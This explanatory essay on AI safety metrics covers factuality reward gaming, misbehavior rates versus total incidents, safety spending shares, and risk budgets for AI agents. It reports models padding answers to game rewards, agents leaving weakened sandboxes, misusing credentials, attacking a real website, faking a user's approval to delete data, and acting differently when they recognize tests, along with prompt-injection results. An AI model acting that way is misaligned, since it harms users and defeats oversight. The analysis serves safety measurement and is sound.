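Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe two ways a model can raise the share of true claims in an answer without correcting any errors. It can make fewer claims, since one correct fact scores as well as 50. It can also dilute its errors by adding true claims that have little to do with the question. Early in their work, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about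 immigration law. If half of an answer's 20 claims are false, adding 30 true ones raises the share of true claims from 50 to 80 percent but leaves all ten false claims in place.

To discourage both tactics, Chen and colleagues combined three rewards:

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μQ

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that a checking program can support with web searches. The first term is close to the share of supported claims, and the second rewards detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant. In it, Q is 1 if another language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance.

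The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different versions of this reward. The results are averages over six sets of questions. Dividing by answer length can't explain them, because the training used the Dr. GRPO formula, which leaves out that division. The last column shows how often a separate AI judge preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's.

| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
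|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Most of the improvement over the original model was real, because every version made fewer unsupported claims. But adding the reward for detail raised the share of supported claims from 69.7 to 74.5 percent while the number of unsupported claims rose slightly, from 10.1 to 10.5. The model had added general statements that were true but less relevant, and the judge rated its answers lower. The relevance reward largely corrected this. Also giving detail a high weight led to over 50 percent more unsupported claims than rewarding share and relevance alone, but almost the same share, which is close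 to scaling up supported and unsupported claims together.

Even the first term favors longer answers. Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so an answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.73, while 80 out of 100 scores 0.79. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out this incentive in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and confirm that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

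Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with this reward, using about a tenth of the original amount of training. The model showed no clear sign of padding its answers. In biographies, it made 25.4 claims on average, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. About two fifths of its long answers contained irrelevant claims, but so did those from models trained with other rewards. The short training run may have been too weak to produce the padding that Chen and colleagues saw. It also didn't reproduce most of their improvement in accuracy.

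Amatya and colleagues tested four other factuality methods and found clearer examples of models shrinking the denominator. With one method, the model answered requests for biographies in a single sentence with an average of 0.6 claims, which gave it the highest share of supported claims of any method. The method from *FLAME* raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1 to 21.5 percent in a test of 1,000 short questions, but the model attempted 149 questions instead of 188 and got 32 right instead of 34.

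Other developers have added similar safeguards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts for each question with a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. Amatya and colleagues suggest rewarding only claims that are both supported and relevant. A model could then no longer raise its reward by adding irrelevant facts, but if the reward were still based on the share of claims that qualify, it could add relevant claims that are easy to get right.

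## Misbehavior rates and safety budget shares at AI companies

AI agents can run programs and use accounts on someone's behalf, and developers commonly measure the share of test scenarios in which an agent misbehaves. If that share halves while people use the agent three times as much, the number of incidents rises. Proposals that developers spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety have a similar weakness, because developers can keep that share the same while spending more on both safety research and research that makes models more capable.

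### Leaving the sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported how often its agents reached outside a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for an older model, Claude Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If each model had been tested in 1,000 scenarios, chance could easily explain the difference between 3.1 and 3.3 percent, but not the drop from 39 percent.

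Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, reports that a model sometimes looks for a way out of its sandbox when testers ask for something it can't do inside. Mythos 5.1 also left a sandbox at an outside testing company, which had let it send code to a compiler on another machine. In one of thousands of trials, it sent code that made the compiler fetch files the model had no permission to read. The company then searched its records and found that an earlier model had done the same thing.

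The agent's misbehavior rate in real tasks could be much lower than the 3.1 percent in these tests, because testers choose scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and few customers would weaken a sandbox on purpose. It could also be higher, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The company's main behavioral tests also include few very long tasks and few in which several agents work together, according to the system card.

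### More use at a lower rate

Suppose each use of an agent has a probability p of causing an incident, and incidents are independent. The expected number of incidents in n uses is np. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p, and all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A developer replaces a model with one that causes half as many incidents per use, and customers use the new model three times as much:

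| Model | Incidents per use | Uses | Expected incidents | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0 | 63% |
| New | 0.05% | 3,000 | 1.5 | 78% |

The expected number of incidents rises by half. To keep it at 1, the developer would have to stop at 2,000 uses.

The drop from 39 to 3.1 percent is much larger than the one in this example. If real misbehavior fell by the same factor, people would have to use the new model about 13 times as much before total incidents rose. Use may well grow, though. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a lower price than the previous version's and output up to 30 percent faster. People may also trust a better-behaved agent with more dangerous work, which would increase the harm from each incident.

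A limit on the test rate permits this growth but doesn't reward it, because a developer can't lower the rate by finding more customers. The staffing ratio for robotaxis also permits growth without rewarding it, but it requires the company to add safeguards as use grows, which a limit on the test rate does not.

The formula can exaggerate the chance of an incident when some uses are much riskier than others. The system card gives results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. An automated attacker made 200 attempts against Claude Fable 5.1, the version of the model for general use, in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26 percent of attempts. If every attempt had that chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in every scenario. It succeeded in only 31 of them, so the risk must have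 been concentrated in those.

### Copies that fail together

Incidents may not be independent either. All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behavior. A situation that leads one copy to misbehave will therefore probably mislead others. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a given day:

| | Independent failures | All fail from one cause |
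|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Failures on a day when any occur | Usually 1 to 3 | 1,000 |

Both columns have the same average, and a developer would report the same misbehavior rate for both over many days. But an organization that can handle three incidents a day may not be able to handle 1,000. San Francisco's blackout caused this kind of correlated failure among robotaxis.

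Anthropic has found a situation in which all copies of its models would probably misbehave. It gave models tasks on a simulated desktop that showed a login screen, without providing a password. Every Claude model then available tried to guess or find credentials in 100 percent of runs. Anthropic had discovered during training that some tasks rewarded such guesses, and it removed those tasks from later training. If a software update caused 1,000 of these agents to encounter an unexpected login screen, they might all start guessing at about the same time.

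Separate runs have also repeated the same mistake outside a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company's models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during tests. In one case, described by InfoQ (2026), testers told Claude Opus 4.7 it was in an offline simulation but had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. The fictional company it was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website, which the model found and attacked in four separate runs.

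Different products can share a weakness too. When Fable's safety filters block a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 57 percent of those sent to Opus 5. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so its attack success rate of 9.26 percent came entirely from Opus 4.8. A new attack on Opus 4.8 could affect every product that relies on it.

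### Forecasting behavior too rare to see in tests

Small tests usually miss rare behavior. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 uses, a test with 100 scenarios has a 90 percent chance of finding nothing. A test with 3,000 scenarios would still find nothing about 5 percent of the time, so even that result can't rule out such a rate. Over a million uses, the model would cause about 1,000 incidents.

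*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to get more information from a small test. Testers normally record only whether a model misbehaved. The paper's method instead measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the model will respond with a particular harmful behavior. A prompt that the model refuses almost every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. For a specific harmful sentence, testers can calculate the elicitation probability directly from the probabilities the model gives to each token. For broader kinds of behavior, they have to sample many answers to the same prompt.

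They then look at the most dangerous prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. They found that for large n it approximately follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. They estimate the constants from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and use the formula to predict Q(n) for a much larger number of prompts. For example, suppose k is about 0.3, so that −log Q(n) halves each time n grows tenfold:

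| How rare the prompt is | Elicitation probability | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A test with 1,000 prompts would probably produce no harmful answers. But among 100,000 prompts, the tester should expect to find about one prompt that elicits a harmful answer 10% of the time.

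The probability of at least one harmful answer at deployment combines the risks of all n prompts:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each prompt. Jones and colleagues found that the result can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous.

To test the forecasts, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 prompts seeking instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these prompts to predict how likely the most effective prompt in a larger sample was to obtain the instructions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated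 the probability in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the prompts.

The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a health or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

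A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely, but not to show compliance with a limit on total risk, because a forecast of 100 incidents could mean 10 or 1,000. The experiments also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while popular models answer billions of prompts a day. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test prompts resemble the real ones, but real prompts change as attackers adapt and customers find new uses. They also studied single answers, whereas an agent that works for hours can misbehave in ways that depend on everything it has done so far.

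They also suggest applying the method to real traffic, which would reduce some of these problems. A developer could then use a model's misbehavior rate to set a limit on exposure, by estimating how much longer it can run the model before the risk becomes too high.

### Counting trivial tasks

Adding low-risk tasks can also lower a misbehavior rate. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a day that involve passwords or customer records, and misbehaves in two of them. Its rate is 2 percent. If the company also counts 900 tasks such as fixing document layouts, the rate falls to 0.2 percent, and with 9,900 of them to 0.02 percent, though there are still two incidents a day. A limit on the share of all real tasks in which the agent misbehaves would therefore reward the company for attracting more trivial work.

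A misbehavior rate also depends on the unit of counting. Anthropic monitors how its own staff use its models, and found that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. In one case, the agent needed a user's approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. If each task takes 200 completions and the agent breaks a rule once in every 100 tasks, the rate is 1 percent of tasks but 0.005 percent of completions.

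Changing the unit can reverse a comparison. In another prompt injection test, attackers made 2,800 attempts against each of several models that were operating a computer through its screen. They succeeded twice against Fable 5.1, in two of the 14 scenarios, and five times against Opus 5, all in one scenario. Fable therefore did better than Opus by attempts but worse by scenarios. Anthropic doesn't consider the difference in success rates per attempt meaningful because there were so few successes.

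The choice of cases can also hide a new problem. To compare models over time, Anthropic measured how often they misused credentials in a fixed set of training tasks. Every model did so in fewer than 0.01 percent of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 never did. Across all of its training tasks, including newer ones, the rate for Mythos 5.1 was 0.43 percent. Using a fixed set makes comparisons between models fairer, but measuring only that set would have missed the misuse in the newer tasks.

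Anthropic's broadest test has a similar limitation. For each model tested, another AI model runs about 4,100 sessions from some 2,100 scenarios, and a third model scores each session on several dozen kinds of behavior. Even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for political propaganda, which lowers the average propaganda score. The company therefore regards the scores mainly as a way to compare models.

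The EPA counted only leaded gallons when it limited the average lead content of gasoline, so refiners could not meet the limit by making more unleaded gasoline. A developer could similarly report a separate misbehavior rate for tasks in which an agent has access to something valuable, along with the number of those tasks. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate how many incidents occurred in them.

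### A third of the research budget

Some proposals apply a ratio to the developer's spending instead of the model's behavior. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They argued that training larger models with more computing power can make them more capable but won't solve problems such as how to oversee them or understand their reasoning. Those problems need separate research, which may take years.

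Let S be spending on safety research and C spending on research to make models more capable. The proposal requires S ≥ (S + C)/3, which is the same as

S ≥ C/2

A developer therefore has to spend at least 50 cents on safety for each dollar it spends on capabilities. Suppose it now spends $100 million on capabilities and $5 million on safety:

| What the developer does | Capabilities ($ million) | Safety ($ million) | Safety share |
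|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Moves $30 million to safety | 70 | 35 | 33% |
| Adds $45 million for safety | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Adds the $45 million, then triples both budgets | 300 | 150 | 33% |

Like a staffing minimum, the rule makes growth more expensive without capping it. A developer with a fixed budget would have to cut its capability research, but one that can raise more money could expand both capability and safety research. A developer could also relabel existing work as safety research, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, which makes it both safer and more useful.

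The proposal doesn't limit total risk either, because it regulates spending and not results. But safety research has an advantage over nursing hours, since a better training method can protect every copy of a model at no extra cost, while a nurse can look after only so many residents. Tripling both budgets could therefore reduce total risk if the safety research succeeds, though requiring a share of spending doesn't guarantee that it will. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also wanted governments to impose stricter requirements automatically once models reach certain levels of capability.

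### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new OpenAI team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI argued that humans would not be able to supervise such systems reliably, so it wanted to build an AI system that could do safety research itself. This would take a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of what it had "secured to date".

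Those last words fixed the denominator at its 2023 level. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by then, it owed the team 20, and it would still owe 20, or 2 percent, if it later had 1,000. Basing a limit on past sales caps a fuel company's emissions, but basing OpenAI's promise on past computing power set a minimum for safety research that would not rise as the company grew. The promise could delay some capability research by taking up processors, but it did not limit the computing power OpenAI could buy for that research later, or the risk from its models.

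The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune reported later that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. The 2023 announcement gave neither the total nor a yearly schedule, so outsiders could not check whether the company was keeping its promise.

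## Writing limits that bound an AI agent's total risk

To bound the total harm from AI agents, a rule has to limit either the harm itself or the amount of activity over a stated period. Limiting the rate of misbehavior doesn't do this, and neither does reserving a fixed share of the budget for safety.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A serious error is a payment to the wrong account that the company can't recover. One possible rule allows one serious error per 10,000 actions, while another allows 10 a year. If the agent makes exactly one error per 10,000 actions, the rules have very different effects:

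| | 1,000 actions a day | 50,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a year under the ratio rule | 36.5 | 1,825 |
| Days until the agent uses up the cap | 100 | 2 |
| Error rate needed to work all year under the cap | 1 in 36,500 | 1 in 1,825,000 |

At its current error rate, the agent can take only 100,000 actions a year under the cap. To take 50,000 actions a day all year, it would need an error rate of about 5.5 in 10 million, roughly 180 times lower than it is now.

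The cap can apply to expected errors or to actual ones. An agent expected to make 10 errors a year has about a 5 percent chance of making more than 15, if the errors are independent. Stopping the agent after its tenth actual error requires no estimate of the error rate, but the company may discover errors too late. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents whose owner could tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A circuit breaker stopped the agents when observed losses reached that limit. Total losses were 1.03 times the limit when the breaker registered losses instantly and 2.2 times the limit when it registered them after a delay.

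### Choosing the unit of harm and the period

A cap on the number of errors counts a lost $100 payment the same as a lost $1 million payment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares an agent that occasionally misnames a folder with one that permanently deletes shared documents. The first agent could be safer even if it failed more often.

Mohammadi measures harm in money. Each action uses part of a budget according to the loss that would probably remain after refunds and other remedies, so a canceled draft order uses much less of it than a signed contract. In the simulation, the owner recovers three quarters of a purchase's value on average, but each purchase uses budget equal to 52 percent of its value because the loss exceeds that only 5 percent of the time. A $50,000 order therefore uses $26,000. This method is harder to apply when harms have no common unit, such as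 lost money and leaked medical records, though a company could give each kind of harm its own budget.

The length of the period also matters, because a short one limits sudden bursts and a long one limits slow accumulation. If the payment agent's cap resets every January 1, the agent could make 10 errors on December 31 and 10 more the next day. Applying the cap to any 365 consecutive days prevents this. In Mohammadi's simulation, an attacker who spread a series of transactions over three budget periods got 72 percent of them through, because the budget reset each time.

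### Capping the number of actions

The company could limit the agent to 100,000 actions a year instead of counting its errors. Software can enforce this limit before each action, while an error may go unnoticed for months. But the limit bounds harm only if the estimated error rate is right. If the agent actually makes three errors per 10,000 actions, it will make 30 errors in 100,000 actions.

A limit on the number of actions also gives the agent a reason to do more with each one. If it combines 50 invoices into a single payment, it can pay 50 times as many invoices within the limit, and an error could cost 50 times as much. Capping the total value of payments removes that incentive but can be too strict, since some payments are easy to reverse. In one of Mohammadi's tests, a budget based on unrecoverable loss let agents complete 1.8 times as much business, by value, as a cap on the full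 value of transactions did.

### Keeping the denominator out of the agent's control

If the company keeps a ratio rule, it should divide by something the agent can't increase, such as the number of invoices that suppliers send. Otherwise the agent could lower its error rate by logging harmless balance checks as actions.

The company can still misreport what kind of work the agent does. Suppose 10 percent of payments go abroad, where the agent makes 10 errors per 10,000 payments, and the rest are domestic, where it makes 0.1 per 10,000. The overall rate is 1.09 per 10,000, which breaks the rule. If the company declares that only 5 percent go abroad and an auditor tests that mix, the measured rate is about 0.6, which passes.

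deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a penalty that compares the declared mix with real traffic. In this example, misstating the foreign share by a fraction x adds 2λx² to the expected penalty, where λ is an amount the regulator chooses. If passing is worth $1 million to the company, λ has to be $200 million to make a five-point misstatement unprofitable. But a one-point misstatement would then cost only $40,000, and it would be enough to pass, because the measured rate would be 0.991. deVadoss proves that no finite penalty makes complete honesty the most profitable choice in general, although a larger penalty limits how much excess risk a company can hide.

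### One total for all copies

If each copy of the payment agent has its own cap of 10 errors, 50 copies can make 500. The same problem arises if an agent can create subagents that each get a new cap. If all copies and subagents share one cap, splitting the work among them doesn't increase the number of errors allowed.

Mohammadi's simulated agents each had a purchase limit of $50,000 and a limit on how often they could buy. When a supplier's price spiked, they all had reason to buy at once. Every purchase was within the individual limits, but the fleet exceeded its total loss limit in all 300 runs. With a shared budget, it never did. The gap grew with the fleet:

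| Agents | Loss with individual limits only | Loss with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit | 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | 0.48 times |

Software outside the agents manages the budget. Before each action, it reserves the expected charge so that two agents can't use the same part of the budget, then checks the totals for the agent, its project and the whole company. It blocks the action if any total would exceed its limit, and releases the reservation if the agent cancels. When an attacker tried to move $1.5 million in small transfers, all of it got past the individual limits, but only $459,000 got past the shared budget, no matter how small the transfers were.

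A shared total can still leave out work that an agent passes to another company's agents. deVadoss notes that regulators face a similar problem, since a firm could register one system as several deployments to get several allowances. The regulator should therefore set a single allowance for the firm to divide among its systems. This works only if the regulator knows which deployments belong to the same firm.

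### Limiting the worst day

An annual cap lets a company use its whole allowance in one afternoon. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a bad model update as a shock to every agent in a fleet, so adding agents doesn't spread the risk. Mohammadi found the same kind of dependence in public records of agent tests. When agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84 percent took the same external action.

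The company can limit how much an agent does before someone can notice a problem. Suppose an update causes a serious error in one in 10 actions, and staff take an hour to notice. If the agent's copies take 50,000 actions a day in total, they make about 208 serious errors in that hour. If the company first installs the update on only 2 percent of the copies, the number falls to about four. This helps only if the errors appear during the trial. California's rule for robotaxis addresses a different part of the problem by requiring enough remote capacity for the largest disruption a company plans for.

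A limit on bursts of activity also blocks useful bursts. Mohammadi's shared budget allowed all the routine purchases before the price spike but only 14 percent of the purchases during it. Afterwards, agents could buy little until the next period. Letting a human authority approve up to 50 extra purchases per period restored 93 percent of this later activity but added $75,000 to expected losses.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a risk budget within a single task. Before each step, the system samples possible results, gives the worst ones extra weight and checks whether the resulting score fits within the remaining budget. For one model, this reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 88 to 44 percent, and of attacks hidden in other material from 46 to 14 percent. The budget limits risk scores, which come from fixed rules and another language model,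 so an attack can succeed while the agent stays within budget. Each task has its own budget, so the total allowance grows with the number of tasks.

### Using a cap and a ratio together

A cap alone can be too lenient for an agent that does little. If the payment agent takes only 1,000 actions a year, a cap of 10 errors tolerates one error in every 100 actions. Adding the ratio rule limits the expected errors in n actions to the smaller of

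10 and n/10,000

The ratio is the stricter limit up to 100,000 actions a year, and the cap is stricter above that. China's planned "dual control" of carbon would work the same way if both limits were binding.

The ratio is hard to check for the small deployments where it matters most. To show with 95 percent confidence that its serious error rate is below one in 10,000, an agent needs about 30,000 actions in a row without a serious error. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a year would need about 30 years.

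### A risk budget for a whole mission

Some errors are so harmful that a company wants to limit the chance of even one. Suppose the agent moves all payment records to a new system in three stages, and a failure at any stage would destroy them. The company sets a limit Δ of 1 percent on the chance of failure during the whole mission. If δₜ is the most risk it allows at stage t, then

P(any failure) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ ≤ Δ

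The first inequality is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. It holds whether or not the failures are related. If they always occur together, the probability of at least one failure is only the largest of the three probabilities, so the bound overstates it. The sum of the actual failure probabilities is the expected number of failures, so the budget limits that number as well.

The company can divide the 1 percent however it likes. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares this to dividing any scarce resource. A planner should allow more risk at the steps where doing so saves the most time or money. If the second stage is expensive to make safe and the others are cheap, the company might allow 0.8 percent there and 0.1 percent at each of the others.

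*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) applies such budgets to agents built on language models. It shows that equal shares give the strongest guarantee if each step's limit still holds after all the earlier steps have succeeded. The advantage is tiny. With a 5 percent budget and two steps, equal shares guarantee a 95.06 percent chance of success, compared with 95.04 percent for a split of 4 percent and 1 percent. The split should therefore usually depend on how hard it is to make each step safe.

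Two other proposals deal with uncertainty about how an agent's risks are related. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the risk over an agent's run and blocks an action if the bound is above a threshold. *CENTRY* (2026) adds up risk budgets for three components of an AI system, plus an allowance for interactions between them. It guarantees with high probability that the system's risk stays below the total throughout a fixed period. This guarantee holds only if the allowance is large enough, which is hard to know for a complex system.

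### Budgets for runs with no end

An agent that runs indefinitely can't have the same risk at every step. At one in 10,000, it would use up a 1 percent budget in 100 steps. A schedule that lasts forever has to shrink, for example

δₜ = Δ/(t(t + 1))

Since 1/(t(t + 1)) = 1/t − 1/(t + 1), all the intermediate terms cancel when you add up the first T steps:

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T = Δ(1 − 1/(T + 1))

The total approaches Δ but never reaches it. With Δ at 1 percent:

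| Step | Risk allowed at this step | Total used so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 200 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1 in 11,000 | 0.909% |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 100 million | 0.999% |

An agent taking 1,000 actions a day would reach the last row on its first day, and nobody could verify such a low risk. The schedule is more practical for occasional decisions, such as whether to accept a change to the agent.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, uses a similar schedule for agents that propose changes to their own instructions, memory or tools. A change has to pass R statistical tests, which check that it improves the agent and doesn't make it much worse in other ways. Each test uses two samples, one to measure the change and one to check the automated scorer against a more trusted one. For the jth change, the permitted chance of error in each sample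 is

3α/(π²j²R)

These chances add up to α over an endless series of changes. The count j never resets to 1, even if the agent rejects a change or returns to an earlier version. Later changes need more evidence, but the amount remains feasible. With α at 5 percent and two tests, the 1,000th change needs about 3.8 times as many test cases as the first.

In a simulation where the automated scorer was too generous, ignoring its bias led to accepting a harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 series of updates. Lonkar's method accepted no harmful changes. It rejected about a third of the good changes when each sample had 5,000 cases, but none when each had 20,000. Lonkar hasn't tested the method on a real agent.

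More evidence is essential, because a filter of fixed accuracy eventually has to reject almost everything. Scrivens (2026) proves in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that if such a filter cannot fully distinguish safe changes from unsafe ones, a schedule that shrinks like 1/t² lets it accept only a finite number of useful changes, however long it runs. In one example, a filter that may accept on average at most one of a million unsafe changes could accept only about 87 of a million safe ones, while a method that proves changes safe could accept about 500,000. Scrivens tested such a method on small updates to GPT-2, an early language model, and it accepted 35 percent of the safe ones.

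*SGM* (2025), which also studies systems that modify themselves, says a system can avoid this limit by continuing to gather evidence, but warns that restarting the risk budget can void the original guarantee. deVadoss gives an example of how quickly this happens. Suppose a regulator withdraws a system that fails too often, and the company keeps resubmitting it. If each new test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving the system, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 20 tests is 64 percent. Halving the permitted chance with each test keeps the total below 5 percent, but the chance permitted on the tenth test is then only about 0.005 percent, so even a good system would struggle to pass.

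### False discovery rates and error counts

Statisticians often limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. If R is the number of findings and V the number of false ones, the rate is

E[V/max(R, 1)]

Suppose the payment agent also looks for fraudulent suppliers, and the company stops paying every supplier it flags. The agent flags 100 suppliers, 10 of them honest, so 10 percent of its findings are false. If it then adds 100 obvious frauds to the list, the share falls to 5 percent, but the company still stops paying 10 honest suppliers. This is dilution, with true findings as the harmless units. At 5 percent, a list of 10,000 suppliers could include 500 honest ones. Neither adding obvious frauds nor lengthening the list would loosen a limit on the expected number of false findings, such as E[V] ≤ 10.

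*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) offers a guarantee of the first kind for language models that can release an answer or abstain. With high probability, the error rate among released answers stays close to a chosen level at all times, and the margin narrows as the model releases more. If the chosen level is 1 percent, a million released answers could contain around 10,000 errors.

deVadoss also considers a method called alpha-investing, which could keep approving good systems for longer than the halving schedule. A company starts with an allowance for error, loses some when a system fails its test and earns more when one passes. This controls a version of the false discovery rate. But a company could earn allowance by submitting systems that are sure to pass and spend it on doubtful ones. deVadoss suggests that the share of approved systems that are unacceptable is arguably what a regulator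 cares about. That may be true when a wrong approval does little damage and inspectors can correct it. If one wrong approval could be disastrous, the regulator should limit the number.

### Absolute limits in company policies and laws

AI companies rarely set numerical limits on total risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes risk thresholds, which are defined by an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do. Capability thresholds are the most common for biological threats.

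In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The threshold triggers stronger safeguards, but it depends on the model's abilities, regardless of how many people use it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* similarly assesses how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. One framework described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) sets quantitative thresholds for biological and chemical risks, but they apply to the model's answers, not the total harm.

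Some thresholds are based on the size of a single disaster. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the EU's AI Act and other legal requirements. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it covers foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in one incident. This determines which risks the company has to manage but doesn't limit how likely they can be. A hundred separate incidents with 40 deaths each would not meet the threshold for deaths.

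Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) discusses absolute risk most directly. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that this included a promise to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The version in force since July 2026 makes no such unconditional promise. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the remaining risk from its models, along with recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't commit to following alone. It promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the change broke promises that many people had based important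 decisions on.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes a limit much closer to an absolute cap. Developers would state the total risk from AI that society will accept, such as at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would then work out which capabilities and safeguards are compatible with that limit.

| Rule or proposal | What it sets | Applies to |
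|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "Critical" threshold | A level of capability | Each model |
| Meta's thresholds | How much a model helps an attacker | Each model |
| OpenAI's governance framework | The size of one incident | Each incident |
| Anthropic's reports | An analysis, without a numerical limit | The company's models |
| *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | A chance of harm per year | Society |

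Numerical limits in other industries are often ratios too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an American aviation standard that the probability of a failure preventing safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. If airlines fly 10 times as many hours, they can expect 10 times as many such failures. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, but a country that builds more plants adds to its total risk.

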